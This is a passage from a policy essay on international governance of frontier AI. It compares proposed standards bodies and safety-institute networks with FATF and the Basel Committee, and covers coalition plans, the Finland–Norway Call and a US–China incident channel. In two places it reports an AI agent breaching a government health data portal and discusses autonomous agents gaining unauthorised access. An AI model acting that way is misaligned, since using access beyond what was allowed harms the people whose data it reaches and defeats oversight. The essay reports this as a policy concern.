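3. The body updates its tests, perhaps every quarter, and eventually writes some that developers haven't seen, so that they can't train their models to pass.
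4. Once the tests prove reliable, a frontier model has to pass them before its developer can offer it in the US.

The body could also coordinate a slowdown among the leading developers. This plan combines the first three kinds of standards and starts with the easier ones. It gives a clear way to decide which models need testing but doesn't explain what would count as a failure. According to Axios' *AI godfathers converge on regulations* (2026), Amodei prefers a firmer start, with a federal agency that could block releases from the day it opens, as the Federal Aviation Administration can with aircraft.

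Brookings' *G7 should accept AI standards offer, but make it enforceable* (2026) had already responded to the companies' offer on 1 July, advising the G7 to accept it with two changes: governments and civil society should help write the standards, and companies should have to follow them. It also recommended standards for market conduct, including access to computing power, connections for other companies' applications and audits of how the AI companies behave.

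It argues that companies mainly want to avoid different rules in every country, and that purely technical standards would give them this while letting governments appear to be in control without changing anything. This is a strong argument for enforcement but a weaker one for conduct rules, because governments can enforce a safety standard without also settling who gets to buy computing power. Conduct rules would bring commercial disputes between the US and Europe into a group that needs both for safety work.

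Events since July have favoured the companies' version over Brookings'. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent helped develop a government proposal based on FINRA, according to Lawfare, but the draft executive order behind it stalled. In *谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*, a Chinese account of reporting by The Information, 李 attributes the stall to public opposition from the heads of Meta and Nvidia. The White House then told Google, OpenAI and Anthropic to agree on standards among themselves before the government became more involved.

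The three companies plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI without government oversight. In September, they hoped to launch it by early 2027. According to *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026), it would set standards for testing before release, reporting incidents and certifying auditors. Its enforcement powers remain undefined. A company that broke the rules might lose its membership, but it isn't clear that this would harm the company.

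In a separate proposal on 21 September, OpenAI called for the US to lead international work on common measurements and incident reports through the safety institutes, NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Urges US To Lead Global Safety Standards For Frontier AI* reports. OpenAI specified that the standards would not automatically create licences or mandatory reviews before release. The proposal would make results easier to compare and leave enforcement to each government. Britain may push for more, as its prime minister, Andy Burnham, plans to present ideas for a coalition of willing regulators at the G20 meeting in Florida in December, according to The National's *King Charles leads push against 'misuse' of AI technology* (2026).

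### Three models for the safety institutes

The institutes that OpenAI wants to use could cooperate with different sets of countries. *The Role of AI Safety Institutes in Contributing to International Standards* (Fort, 2024) compares three models for this cooperation by how quickly they could respond to changes in AI, how legitimate other countries would find them and how much expertise they would have.

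| Model | Speed of response | Legitimacy | Expertise | Example of a suitable standard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The 11 signatories of the 2024 Seoul Declaration, all US partners or the US itself | High | Low | High | Safety thresholds for frontier models |
| The US and China, perhaps with the other signatories | Medium | Medium | High | Plans for responding to incidents |
| The joint AI committee of two global standards bodies, ISO and IEC | Low | High | Low | Shared methods for interpretability (understanding how models work inside) |

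Fort sees the three as complementary. The Seoul group could draft a standard quickly and then submit it to the global committee, whose members have equal votes. The ratings are her own judgements, but the global route is clearly slow. ISO and IEC typically revise a standard every five years, while Hassabis wants to revise AI tests every three months.

Progress since 2024 has been uneven. The Network resembles the first model, plus Kenya. It has produced guidance on measurement but not common safety thresholds, which Fort gave as an example of what like-minded countries could agree on. The Paris Declaration also promises shared technical standards, but without the US.

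Fort's second model was right about the subject, since the US–China dialogue covers incident warnings, and officials from both countries held safety talks in September 2026. But *OpenAI Calls for US to Lead Global AI Standards* (2026) questions whether Beijing would trust the US to define the standards. A plan that the two governments write together avoids that problem better than one that China receives from an American-led forum.

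The global committee had already published 31 AI standards when Fort wrote, but most of its work had gone into general terms and risk management and little into frontier safety. OpenAI takes part in the committee and has since helped found the Appia Foundation, which will turn international standards into criteria that outside assessors can check. Fort expected the state institutes to coordinate these separate efforts, but much of the newest work, including Appia and the planned Standards Authority, has come from companies.

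### The Financial Action Task Force

None of these bodies can force a developer to comply. Brookings points to two financial groups, including the Financial Action Task Force (FATF), that faced the same problem and, in its view, wrote standards that were voluntary only in name.

The G7 created FATF at its Paris summit in 1989 to stop drug traffickers from laundering their profits through banks. The group started with 16 members: the G7 countries, eight other states and the European Commission. A year later it published 40 recommendations, under which governments should make laundering a crime and require banks to identify their customers and report suspicious transactions.

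FATF then widened its mandate in steps. In 1996 it extended the rules beyond drug money to the proceeds of other serious crimes. It took on terrorist financing in October 2001, weeks after the September 11 attacks, and the financing of weapons of mass destruction in 2008. It added cryptocurrency businesses in 2018 and 2019. FATF could reuse existing tools at each step, since a bank that knows its customers can look for terrorists' money as well as traffickers'.

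By 2023 FATF had 40 members, including two regional organisations, although it had suspended Russia. Nine regional bodies also apply its standards, and more than 200 countries and territories have promised to follow them.

Enforcement starts with peer review. Experts from other countries examine a government's laws, visit the country and write a report, which the members then discuss. The reviewers grade the country on each of the 40 recommendations. Since 2013 they have also graded how well the country's system works in practice, because a country can pass a good law and never use it.

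FATF can put a country with serious failings on a public list. In 2000 and 2001 it named 23 jurisdictions as uncooperative, and by 2006 all had done enough to leave the list. Today a "grey list" covers countries that have agreed to fix their problems under closer monitoring, and a "black list" covers the worst cases, which in 2025 were North Korea, Iran and Myanmar.

FATF can't fine anyone, so much of the pressure comes from banks. They may charge customers from a listed country more, take longer to check their payments or refuse their business. Julia Morse found in *Blacklists, Market Enforcement, and the Global Regime to Combat Terrorist Financing* (2019) that listing pushed governments to pass laws against terrorist financing.

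The evidence on economic costs is more mixed. *The Impact of Gray-Listing on Capital Flows* (Kida and Paetzold 2021), an International Monetary Fund working paper, estimates that grey-listing reduces the capital flowing into a country by an average of 7.6% of GDP. Listed countries often have other problems that deter investors, so the effect is hard to isolate. *Did Blacklisting Hurt the Tax Havens?* (Kudrle 2009) found no consistent effect of earlier blacklists on banking investment. The threat of listing may therefore work partly because governments fear the economic cost, whatever its actual size.

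The evidence that FATF changed laws is also stronger than the evidence that it reduced crime. In 2011 the UN's drugs and crime office estimated that authorities seized less than 1% of the criminal money moving through the financial system. Michael Findley, Daniel Nielson and Jason Sharman tested the rules by posing as customers and emailing more than 3,700 firms that set up companies. Nearly half of the replies included no request for proper proof of identity. Firms in rich countries did worse than firms in tax havens, although rich countries helped write the rules.

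The rules have also had side effects. Checking a charity in a war zone or a small money-transfer firm can cost a bank more than the account earns, so some banks close such accounts, a practice known as de-risking. Some governments have also used the rules on terrorist financing to harass non-profit groups. FATF began to study these unintended consequences in 2021. An AI standard could cause similar harm if cloud companies found it cheaper to reject every small developer from a listed country than to check each one.

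### The Basel Committee

Brookings' other example is the Basel Committee on Banking Supervision. The central bank governors of the Group of Ten (G10) rich economies set it up in 1974 after the failure of Herstatt, a West German bank. Regulators closed Herstatt after its trading partners had paid it in German marks but before they received their dollars. Brookings describes the committee as a creation of G7 leaders after the 2008 financial crisis, but that crisis led to Basel III, the committee's third main set of capital rules.

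A bank's capital is the money, mostly from shareholders, that absorbs its losses. The first Basel accord, in 1988, required banks to hold capital equal to at least 8% of their assets, adjusted for risk. Ordinary company loans counted in full and home mortgages counted for half, so a bank needed $8 million of capital for $100 million of company loans and $4 million for $100 million of mortgages.

The committee's decisions have no legal force. Its members promise to carry them out, and each country then writes its own rules. In the US, the banking agencies draft regulations and invite public comment, while in the EU the member governments and the European Parliament pass laws. National supervisors inspect the banks and can stop one from paying dividends if it has too little capital.

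OpenAI's September proposal resembles this arrangement in combining common technical standards with national decisions. But Basel members commit to adopting their standards, whereas InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει διεθνή πρότυπα ασφάλειας για τα προηγμένα μοντέλα AI* (2026) reports that governments would decide whether to adopt the AI standards.

Even that commitment leaves governments some room to deviate. In 2014 a peer review found the EU's version of Basel III "materially non-compliant", but the committee did not penalize the EU. The US applied the full rules only to its largest banks. Silicon Valley Bank, which failed in 2023, was exempt from some of the rules on holding enough cash and easily sold assets.

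Basel also had the problem that the safety institutes had with mathematics questions. Large banks could use their own models to judge how risky their loans were, so a bank could look safer than its rival because it had measured the same loans differently. In 2013 the committee published an exercise in which 32 banks assessed the same hypothetical loans. Their assessments differed enough to move some banks' capital ratios two percentage points up or down from a 10% benchmark.

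The first accord is somewhat encouraging for a small group with a strong market. In January 1987 the US and Britain agreed on common capital rules. Japan, whose banks held less capital and were expanding quickly abroad, then had to consider how those banks would be treated in New York and London. It joined the talks, and the wider group reached its accord in 1988. Thomas Oatley and Robert Nabors argue in *Redistributive Cooperation* (1998) that American politicians wanted stricter rules for their own banks without those banks losing business to Japanese ones. On this account, the accord improved safety partly by shifting costs to a competitor.

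### What would make AI developers comply

To make international payments, a bank needs other banks to deal with it, and for payments in dollars it usually needs one in the US. A bank excluded from those networks can quickly lose much of its foreign business. AI developers don't depend on a network in exactly the same way, but governments could pressure them in several other ways.

The most direct incentive to meet common standards is access to a market. Hassabis's plan would eventually keep any model that failed the tests out of the US, wherever it came from. That would matter a great deal to a company that sells its models, but less to a developer that gives away its weights, because people can download them from abroad and run them on their own computers. Barring models from the market would do nothing about those a company uses only internally, which is where some of the risk of losing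 control arises.

Access to chips and rented computing power could be used as leverage earlier, since a developer needs both before it has anything to release. But as in Amodei's coalition, this would put pressure mainly on foreign developers, not American ones. The same is true of access to frontier models, which OpenAI hopes will reward countries that follow the rules. It gives allies a reason to accept the standards without giving American developers a reason to meet them.

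Private investors and insurers could put some pressure on the American companies. In July, Claims Journal (2026) reported that OpenAI and Anthropic were considering selling shares to the public within a year. A bad audit could then raise the cost of a company's insurance and lower its share price. For this to work, auditors would have to apply common standards and publish at least a summary of their findings. It would also help if developers didn't choose and pay their own auditors. Nguyen and colleagues compare auditors chosen and paid this way to the credit-rating agencies before 2008, which earned their fees from the companies whose debt they rated.

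The analogy with banking is weakest on private firms' incentives. A bank that deals with a reckless bank may not get its money back, so it has its own reason to check. A business that buys an AI model mostly cares whether it works, and has little reason to ask whether the model could help a stranger make a pathogen, because the harm would fall on other people. Investors would react to a large legal bill, but less to a small chance of a disaster that would bankrupt the company anyway. Governments would therefore have to do more of the enforcement for AI than they did for FATF standards, and for most leading developers that means the US government.

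The US accepted the Basel rules for its own banks partly because Japanese banks would have to follow them too. It might likewise accept binding thresholds for its AI companies more readily if Chinese developers faced similar ones. A standards group without China could still improve testing among its members, but it would struggle to assure the US that Chinese developers would face similar thresholds.

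### Rules that outsiders did not write

Countries that had no part in drafting FATF's recommendations still had to follow them. Its first list of uncooperative jurisdictions, in June 2000, had 15 names, none of them members, including Nauru, Niue and the Cook Islands. FATF has since put members on its grey list, including Iceland, Turkey and South Africa, but never a G7 country. The Basel Committee was just as exclusive for most of its history. Dozens of countries outside the committee adopted its 1988 accord, yet China, India and Brazil gained seats only in 2009.

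The current AI plans could repeat this pattern even among allies. Nguyen and colleagues expect governments in Brussels, London, Seoul and Tokyo to hesitate before accepting an industry-funded American body. They recommend reserving seats for allied governments and public-interest groups from the start, and funding the standards from outside the industry. Companies would pay for shared testing tools instead. These measures wouldn't help a country that is neither an ally nor a developer, but they would stop companies from writing their own rules.

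According to 李, the three companies' planned authority would probably leave Meta and many open-source developers out of its first round of assessments, though its standards could bind them later if their models became capable enough. Some people in the industry worry that these developers would then have to meet requirements their competitors wrote. Hassabis's plan partly addresses this by putting open-source representatives on the board.

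How much the objection matters depends on the kind of standard. A published measurement method places very little burden on outsiders, and Kenya's institute could use one on any model it can access. Process standards and thresholds impose a real burden, but under Hassabis's plan they would apply only to frontier models, so most countries would have no company that had to follow them. Those countries would still have an interest in which dangers the tests covered and whether the tests worked in their languages.

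China has much more at stake, because its developers would have to hand over unreleased models to an American-led body and pass its tests to enter the US market. Nguyen and colleagues warn that a body with early access to every leading model would become one of the world's most valuable targets for spies, and Beijing would surely consider that risk too. China could more easily accept a common method that Chinese testers apply at home, with both sides publishing enough detail for the other to judge the result.

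## The case for admitting more states before adding more issues

Some critics think the main defect of small AI groups is that they leave out too many states. They would let more states help write the safety rules before giving a group other issues to handle. Jordan Ryan, a former UN official, makes this case against Amodei's plan in *The Limits of a Coalition of Democracies* (2026). He agrees with Amodei that governments should be able to block dangerous models, but he objects to the coalition, which he sees as a closed group that treats universal membership as a distant hope. A pathogen designed with a frontier model would infect people in member and non-member countries alike.

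### Verification and legitimacy

Ryan argues that a closed group would struggle to verify that others keep their promises. Inspectors have to see the places where the risks are, and some of these are in countries the coalition doesn't trust. The group would also lack legitimacy, because states are less likely to obey rules they had no part in making.

These two arguments support admitting different members. The US and China develop most frontier models, so a body that could inspect both would cover most of the danger at its source. Inspectors would learn very little about what happens inside a laboratory if a hundred other states joined, but they would learn more about what happens afterwards. Australia, for example, found that an OpenAI agent had breached a government health data portal, according to VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*. The victims of an incident may know things about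 it that the developer doesn't know or would rather not report.

Legitimacy depends more on how many countries take part, and on whether the most exposed ones have a say. Ryan points to countries whose hospitals have little spare capacity, whose infrastructure has weak cyber defences, or whose economies rely on a few digital platforms. In Amodei's essay, developing countries appear only as recipients of benefits that the coalition might hand out. Ryan thinks this is especially awkward for democracies, since their claim to make rules for others rests on letting people take part.

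He takes his model from the nuclear age. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty and the IAEA's safeguards were for rivals as well as friends. The US and the Soviet Union were members of the treaty from the start, but China and France, which both had nuclear weapons, didn't join until 1992. The precedent is therefore better evidence for bringing in the main rival early than for waiting until every state is ready.

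Ryan also raises a case that counts against him. In 2001 the US rejected a draft protocol for checking compliance with the Biological Weapons Convention, and a decade of negotiation collapsed. He concludes that because verification is hard, governments should start designing it for AI early. That is sensible but only a partial answer, because the convention already had well over a hundred members, and their number did not help when one powerful member refused the inspections.

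He proposes four steps:

- The UN General Assembly would start a process on verifying frontier AI.
- The states most exposed to biological and cyber risks would have a central role in setting standards for testing and reporting.
- Arms-control specialists would help design checks that work when rivals distrust each other.
- A body with wider legitimacy than any one coalition would certify the most dangerous systems and restrict them where necessary.

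The second step is the easiest because existing groups such as the Network could take it without a new treaty. The fourth step would require the US to let an outside body restrict its companies.

### The Call for Control of Frontier AI Models

Three months after Ryan's article, a group of leaders asked for something similar. Finland's president, Alexander Stubb, and Norway's prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, launched their appeal on 21 September 2026, while governments were gathering in New York for the UN General Assembly. The text, which the President of the Republic of Finland published as *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026), contains three requests:

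1. Companies should develop transparent safety protocols. These should include mandatory testing before deployment and independent evaluation by people with enough access to assess the risks.
2. Governments and regional organisations should coordinate common standards and share reports of serious incidents. They should also make sure that countries in every region have access to scientific expertise and trusted evaluation.
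3. UN member states should build on existing mechanisms and explore creating an international institution. It could set standards, enable verification and convene states when models cross capability thresholds.

The first request is oddly addressed to companies, which can't make a test mandatory for their competitors. Only governments could do that. The third is the most ambitious. Støre compared the proposed institution to the IAEA, according to *Norway, Finland propose international body to oversee AI development* (News, 2026), but the signatories only asked UN members to "explore" creating it. The Call sets no thresholds and creates neither an agency nor a compulsory testing regime (Hindustan Times, 2026).

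At the launch, 22 leaders had signed, representing 20 countries and the European Commission (both Finland's president and its prime minister signed). Eleven of the countries were European. The others were Australia, Bahrain, Canada, Kazakhstan, Kenya, Singapore, South Africa, Turkey and the United Arab Emirates. The appeal was about including everyone, but no Latin American country had signed, and neither had the US, China, Britain or France. The Tribune's *AI rules cannot be a US-China duopoly* (2026) notes that India, Japan and South Korea were also missing.

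The list remained open, and by 30 October more than 30 leaders had endorsed the Call, according to PYMNTS's *Middle Powers Can Lead on AI Safety* (2026). That is quick growth for less than six weeks, though signing requires little of a government.

Governments can also work with the Call's sponsors without signing it. On 12 November Britain and Norway agreed to share practices on AI security and testing and to look for ways their international initiatives could reinforce each other. Their agreement, the Cabinet Office's *United Kingdom-Norway Joint Statement of intent on Artificial Intelligence* (2026), creates no legal obligations and doesn't mention the Call.

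In giving his reason for signing, Singapore's prime minister, Lawrence Wong, wrote that effective safeguards need international cooperation because the risks cross borders. Ryan gives much the same reason for a wider group. The Straits Times' *Singapore joins EU and other nations in call for control* reports that Wong also wanted to find practical ways to involve more countries.

Matthias Spielkamp, who runs the Berlin civil rights group AlgorithmWatch, objects to the Call, arguing that negotiating a global agreement takes years and that companies will carry on in the meantime. In his view, governments have lost control of the companies rather than the technology. He would have the EU and the US enforce existing European law and laws against computer intrusion, and threaten executives with prison or their companies with fines in the billions, as cash.ch's *Staatschefs fordern strenge Kontrolle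 hochentwickelter KI* reports.

Spielkamp is right about the timing, and Europe can enforce its own laws while UN talks continue. But his plan relies heavily on the American government, which has so far preferred voluntary commitments from its largest developers. It would also leave most countries dependent on prosecutors in Brussels and Washington.

### Closing markets to untested models

In a Project Syndicate commentary that PYMNTS summarises, Gordon LaForge and Robert C. Orr suggest that a group of middle powers could put pressure on developers directly by making access to their combined markets conditional on safety requirements, including pre-deployment tests and independent audits. They name India, Japan, South Korea, Brazil, South Africa and the EU's members as possible participants.

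Admitting more states would give an arrangement more power over developers. In an invented example, a developer earns $60 million a year in profit from a middle-sized country, and meeting that country's safety requirements would cost $100 million a year in fees and delays, so the developer would leave. If ten such countries accepted the same tests, leaving them all would cost the developer $600 million a year in profit, so it would pay the $100 million and stay. But if each country required its own tests, compliance could cost $1 billion a year, and the developer would have reason to leave all ten.

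The countries would need a common test at least as much as each other's participation, so it is hard to admit states first and settle the standards later. LaForge and Orr seem to recognise this. They also want middle powers to pool money for safety research, share testing facilities and set up common systems to monitor and report incidents. They would like a coordinated agenda, with clear red lines for developers, in time for the AI summit in Geneva in June 2027.

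The proposal has weak points. India, Japan and South Korea are among the largest markets on the list, and none of them signed the Call at its launch. A government might also hesitate to risk losing access to the best models, or to provoke Washington, which has already used its technological lead to press Britain on regulation. Like Hassabis's plan, the proposal would also miss models that developers use only internally.

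### The case for a committed core

The classic argument for starting small comes from George Downs, David Rocke and Peter Barsoom's *Managing the Evolution of Multilateralism* (1998). In their model, states differ in how much cooperation they want. If all of them form a group at once, its rules have to suit the reluctant states, so its commitments are shallow. If the keenest states form it alone, they can set deep commitments and admit others as they become willing to accept something close to the existing level. The group may grow large and still have deeper commitments than if all the states had formed it together.

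Suppose seven states are deciding how long developers must leave a new model with independent testers before release. They would like 90, 80, 70, 40, 20, 10 and 10 days. If all seven found the group and decide by majority, they will settle on 40 days, because four states want at least that long and four want no longer. If the first three found the group alone, they will settle on 80. The state that wanted 40 days must then decide whether the benefits of membership, such as early warnings, are worth accepting a testing period 40 days longer than it wanted.

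In this example, the order of entry isn't enough by itself. If all seven eventually joined and could change the rule by majority, they would bring it back to 40 days. The founders therefore need to make commitments hard to weaken, such as by requiring six of the seven to agree, or else wait until newcomers want stricter testing. The European Union grew in roughly this way. Six countries founded its predecessor in the 1950s, and applicants must adopt the existing body of EU law before they join.

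Applying this approach to AI raises a problem that trade groups don't have. Countries that cut tariffs on each other's goods benefit even if nobody else joins. But if Norway and Finland promised each other to test every frontier model built on their soil, the leading developers, which are based elsewhere, wouldn't have to change anything. A committed core therefore needs some power over developers outside its borders. It could gain some by closing its markets to untested models, and the American companies that signed the Paris Declaration gave that group a little more power of this kind.

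The model also depends on latecomers accepting rules that others wrote. China has done this before, largely because it wanted secure access to foreign markets. It applied to rejoin the world trading system in 1986 and accepted many conditions over 15 years of negotiations before entering the WTO in 2001. In AI, the most attractive reward would probably be advanced chips, which the US and its partners are trying to withhold. A safety group that can't offer China technology has much less to persuade it with, so it would do better to give China a part in writing the rules.

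The history of cyberspace rules suggests that a small group can still include rivals. The Indian Express' *AI global governance needs China to sign on* notes that the UN first convened a Group of Governmental Experts on the subject in 2004. The experts took about a decade to establish that international law applies to cyberspace. In 2015 they agreed on 11 voluntary norms, including one against attacking critical infrastructure, and the General Assembly endorsed them. The experts came from only 20 states, but those included the US, China and Russia.

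The next round of talks broke down in 2017. The General Assembly then set up two parallel groups, one backed by the US and the other sponsored by Russia and open to every UN member. In 2021 both reaffirmed the same 11 norms. The earlier agreement survived after the talks were opened to all members, but the norms remained non-binding.

The article concludes from this that rivals can agree on norms only if they all take part, and that AI develops too fast for a ten-year process. The first point favours admitting China early, and the second favours keeping the group small. A group of perhaps 20 states is compatible with both, provided that the US and China are willing to join.

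### Can China join the safety work but not the technology work?

The supporters of these positions disagree most sharply about China. Amodei's coalition would both deny chips to adversaries and write safety rules, so it would exclude China from the rule-making as well as the chip supply. The compact that the Geneva Centre's article defends would include China but cover only extreme risks. That is realistic only if the US can withhold technology from China while the two countries cooperate on safety. They tried this in the autumn of 2026.

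On 20 September Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent met Chinese officials led by Vice Premier He Lifeng in New York and proposed that the two governments alert each other to AI incidents. *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the proposal left out export controls on chips. Leaving them out made the proposal easier to discuss, because the two sides did not have to settle the chip dispute first.

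A few days later, Xi Jinping and Donald Trump agreed in Washington to set up an AI dialogue and a communication channel for incidents. The official Chinese list of outcomes, in Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026), describes the dialogue as an exchange of views on the risks and benefits of AI, with the next meeting in November. The White House description, given in The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026), is almost identical but uses "super intelligence", Trump's preferred term, instead of "AI". The two governments therefore seem to have understood the agreement in the same way, at least at this level of detail.

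Trump was blunt about the channel's limits. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* quotes him as refusing to put "brakes" on American AI and accusing others of wanting to stop American progress because the US was ahead of China. "When you're leading, you don't open it up to each other," he added. Sharing warnings about incidents, at least, doesn't require the leading country to slow down.

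The dialogue could still go somewhat further than warnings. According to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026), Bessent said on 10 November that he expected the two countries to exchange best practices for evaluating and testing advanced models before release, and to discuss how to keep human judgement in command.

Ten states, including Singapore, signed the San Francisco Declaration on 15 November. The next day, the US Commerce Department tightened its chip controls to stop Chinese firms from using advanced American chips in other countries' data centres. CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* reports that the rule requires licences for shipments to Brazil, Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand, but exempts companies headquartered in the US. Joining the American group therefore did not spare Singapore from American controls.

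China's commerce ministry threatened countermeasures. Even so, when Xi and Trump met in Shenzhen on 19 November, the day the rule took effect, Xi called for more coordination against AI's safety risks and for keeping AI under human control, according to *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026) in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times. The official Chinese summary promised greater cooperation on AI. The US had not yet released its own account when NDTV published *Xi Jinping Leans On Trump As China Seeks To Contain Chip War*.

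The US had therefore tightened its controls on technology without driving China away from the safety talks. Bessent was working on both. CNA reports that shortly before Shenzhen, he complained that the Commerce Department was taking too long to restrict exports of certain Nvidia chips to China. He evidently did not think he had to choose between tougher controls and an incident channel.

But this was an easy test, because China gave up nothing by continuing to talk and had other reasons to stay friendly with Trump, including an unfinished tariff deal. George Chen, a consultant who was in Shenzhen, said in The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* that farm trade was easier to advance than AI or chip controls. Guo Shan, a research economist, told CNA that a scandal over Nvidia chips allegedly diverted to China had probably reduced the chance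 of talks on AI safety. Beijing could see an internal fight in Washington and did not know whom to talk to.

### An agreed channel that does not work yet

The two leaders agreed to the incident channel in September but left most of its design for later. On 3 October, *U.S. to propose emergency AI notification system with China* (Brown, 2026) still described it as something Washington would propose. *U.S. and China Develop Direct Alert Channel for Superintelligence Incidents* (EconoTimes, 2026) notes that Bessent's November speech gave no start date and no details on how officials would handle an alert. The reports from Shenzhen gave no start date either.

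The Tribune compares it to the hotline that Washington and Moscow set up in 1963. The two sides then had a fairly clear idea of what a nuclear incident was, but the US and China haven't agreed on what an AI incident is or what each owes the other when one occurs.

Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told VOA that each country would first need to make its own major AI companies report serious incidents. The two governments would then have to agree on when to tell each other about incidents, and would probably need technical staff to run the system. The US took a first step with the reporting requirement it announced in October.

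The experts VOA interviewed suggested different thresholds. Triolo thought an alert was likely if an autonomous agent gained unauthorised access to websites or other online resources in either country. Kyle Chan of Brookings expected the governments to focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental AI-driven attack that shuts down a hospital. Melanie Sisson, also of Brookings, thought an incident affecting nuclear command systems should quickly reach both leaders.

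Triolo's threshold would give earlier warning, but it could produce many more alerts, and each might reveal something about an American or Chinese model. Chan's would protect more secrets, but its warnings might come too late to prevent harm. The governments could use both, with technical staff exchanging brief notices about break-ins and ministers dealing only with serious damage. Sisson also separates accidents in AI research from deliberate attacks. The channel should work better for accidents, because a government that had launched an attack would be unlikely to announce it.

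Even a working channel between Washington and Beijing would leave out everyone else. For example, it would not have carried a warning to Canberra about the OpenAI agent in Australia's health portal. The Tribune warns that the two powers could settle between themselves what counts as an incident or a capability threshold, then present the result to the world. It calls for India to help shape these definitions now. This is a good argument for wider membership in incident reporting, where a small country can both learn and contribute, but a weaker one for letting 190 states into a conversation about an accident at a Chinese laboratory while it is still going on.

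### Chinese and American objections to each other's forums

Beijing's complaint that the San Francisco Declaration was exclusive fits its wider position. China presents AI as a matter of countries' right to develop and wants the UN at the centre of its governance, according to The Indian Express. In Shanghai in July 2025, Premier Li Qiang proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization and suggested the city as its headquarters.

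Many developing countries find the offer attractive, and developers across Asia, Africa and Latin America already build on China's open-weight models. But a body based in Shanghai would give China considerable influence over the agenda, just as Pax Silica does for the US. India belongs to Pax Silica, but the Tribune reports that it has stayed out of the Shanghai body because India and China distrust each other. China's support for the UN also has limits. It did not sign the Call at the launch, even though the Call proposes a UN-based institution.

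At the UN Security Council in September, Michael Kratsios, Trump's science and technology adviser, rejected any centralised international control of AI, The Indian Express reports. Trump told Asia-Pacific leaders in Shenzhen that the US opposes "any form of globalist regulation". Yet that same week he told Fox News that he and Xi both wanted moderate safety regulations and would work on them together, according to CNA. He seems to object less to a deal with China than to an institution that could overrule the US.

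These objections make the institution in the Call's third request unlikely for now. A UN body could convene states without American approval, but it couldn't verify what happens in American laboratories. The objections also make it unlikely that China would join a group designed in Washington. The Indian Express warns that a safety regime without China would become a "Western club" and invite a rival Chinese bloc with its own standards. It advises middle powers to build something that both the United States and China can join later. Any that do so should probably leave the most contested rules open, because China is unlikely to accept rules that are already final.

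### Separate bodies for safety and technology security

On balance, the events of the autumn favour separate bodies. Bessent could propose the incident channel because he left chip controls out of it. Some of America's partners also behave as if the two tasks are separate. In September, Australia, Singapore and the United Arab Emirates signed the Call, which asked for a safety institution open to all UN members. In November they signed the San Francisco Declaration and joined a technology group that excludes China. A single body for both tasks would have forced them to choose.

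The separation must be practical as well as formal. An incident notice could describe what a model did, which systems it reached and how to stop it, without describing how the developer built it. Staff who handle these notices should not also decide which Chinese companies may buy chips. Otherwise the Chinese government would have reason to fear that an honest report of an accident could lead to new sanctions.

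China's past conduct is a reason for caution. In August 2022, after Nancy Pelosi, the speaker of the US House of Representatives, visited Taiwan, China suspended climate talks with the US and cancelled several military ones. In 2024 it suspended arms control talks in response to American weapons sales to Taiwan. Having separate negotiators and meetings did not protect these talks. Existing channels can also go unanswered, as in February 2023, when China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart after the US shot down a Chinese balloon.

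The next dispute over chips should provide better evidence. A bill in Congress would restrict sales of chipmaking equipment to China, and one analyst told CNA that Beijing would probably treat this as a major red line. The tariff truce also expires on 10 January 2027. If China retaliated with its usual tools, such as limits on rare earths, but kept the incident channel open, the case for separation would be much stronger. A real warning passed between the two countries during such a dispute would be even stronger evidence.

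If China closed the channel instead, separate bodies would have failed to protect the safety work, and Washington might have to negotiate over chips and safety together. It might also have to do so if Beijing offered to let foreign experts inspect its leading laboratories in return for chips, because the US would have to weigh a large gain in safety against a loss of technological advantage. Separation would also fail if incident notices proved useless without technical details that export controls forbid either side to share.

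## What happened to earlier groups when their agendas grew

Several small groups have taken on new subjects since they began, and their records can help test the claims about scope. The Financial Action Task Force widened its mandate successfully, mostly by applying tools it already had. The Quad, AUKUS and the international talks on AI have had more mixed results. Each case is easier to judge if we know why the members added issues, how much they delivered, what happened to the original work and whether other states joined.

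### The Quad before and after 2021

Australia, India, Japan and the US first worked as a group of four when they coordinated relief after the Indian Ocean tsunami of December 2004. In May 2007 Japan's prime minister, Shinzo Abe, proposed the Quadrilateral Security Dialogue (the Quad). RAND's *After 18 Years, Has the Quad Failed?* (2025) describes his aim as a coalition of democracies to counterbalance China. His agenda included promoting democracy, responding to disasters and helping the four militaries operate together.

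The dialogue lasted less than a year. Abe resigned in September 2007, and China and several Southeast Asian countries worried that the four were building an exclusive security bloc. Australia's new government wanted closer trade with China and pulled out in February 2008. The group did not meet again until November 2017. By then Indian and Chinese troops had faced off at Doklam in the Himalayas, and Australia was worried about Chinese influence operations.

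This history makes it hard to identify the Quad's core purpose. If the group began in 2004, its core purpose is disaster relief and security was the first addition, but if it began in 2007, its core purpose is balancing China and the civilian projects came later. India's Ministry of External Affairs' *Quad* (2026) follows the first version and states that the group's formal name is the "Quad", without the word "security".

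The four Quad leaders held their first summit by video in March 2021 and set up work on vaccines, climate change and critical technologies. They took up vaccines, a civilian issue, partly because of the pandemic and partly to compete with China. China had pledged a billion vaccine doses to African countries and 150 million to Southeast Asia, and Think Global Health reports that several officials in Quad countries said privately that "health became an issue because of China".

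Later Quad meetings kept adding projects. RAND's list includes cancer research, ports, coastguard training, solar cells, AI in agriculture and semiconductor supply chains. RAND puts the total funding for everything except vaccines at less than $50 million. The Quad Fellowship, for example, gave 50 graduate students $20,000 each in 2024, and 80% of the money went to students from the four member countries.

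### What happened to the vaccines

Critics often cite the vaccine programme as evidence that the Quad promised too much. RAND compares 290 million doses delivered with 1.2 billion promised by the end of 2022, but the 1.2 billion figure and the 2022 deadline come from different pledges.

The first pledge, in March 2021, was that the US would help finance Biological E, an Indian manufacturer, so that it could make at least a billion vaccine doses by the end of 2022 (White House, *Fact Sheet*, 2021). Under the second, the four countries would donate more than 1.2 billion doses worldwide, according to a leaders' statement from September 2021 (Daily Compilation of Presidential Documents, 2021). These would be in addition to doses they financed through COVAX, the international scheme that supplied vaccines to poorer countries.

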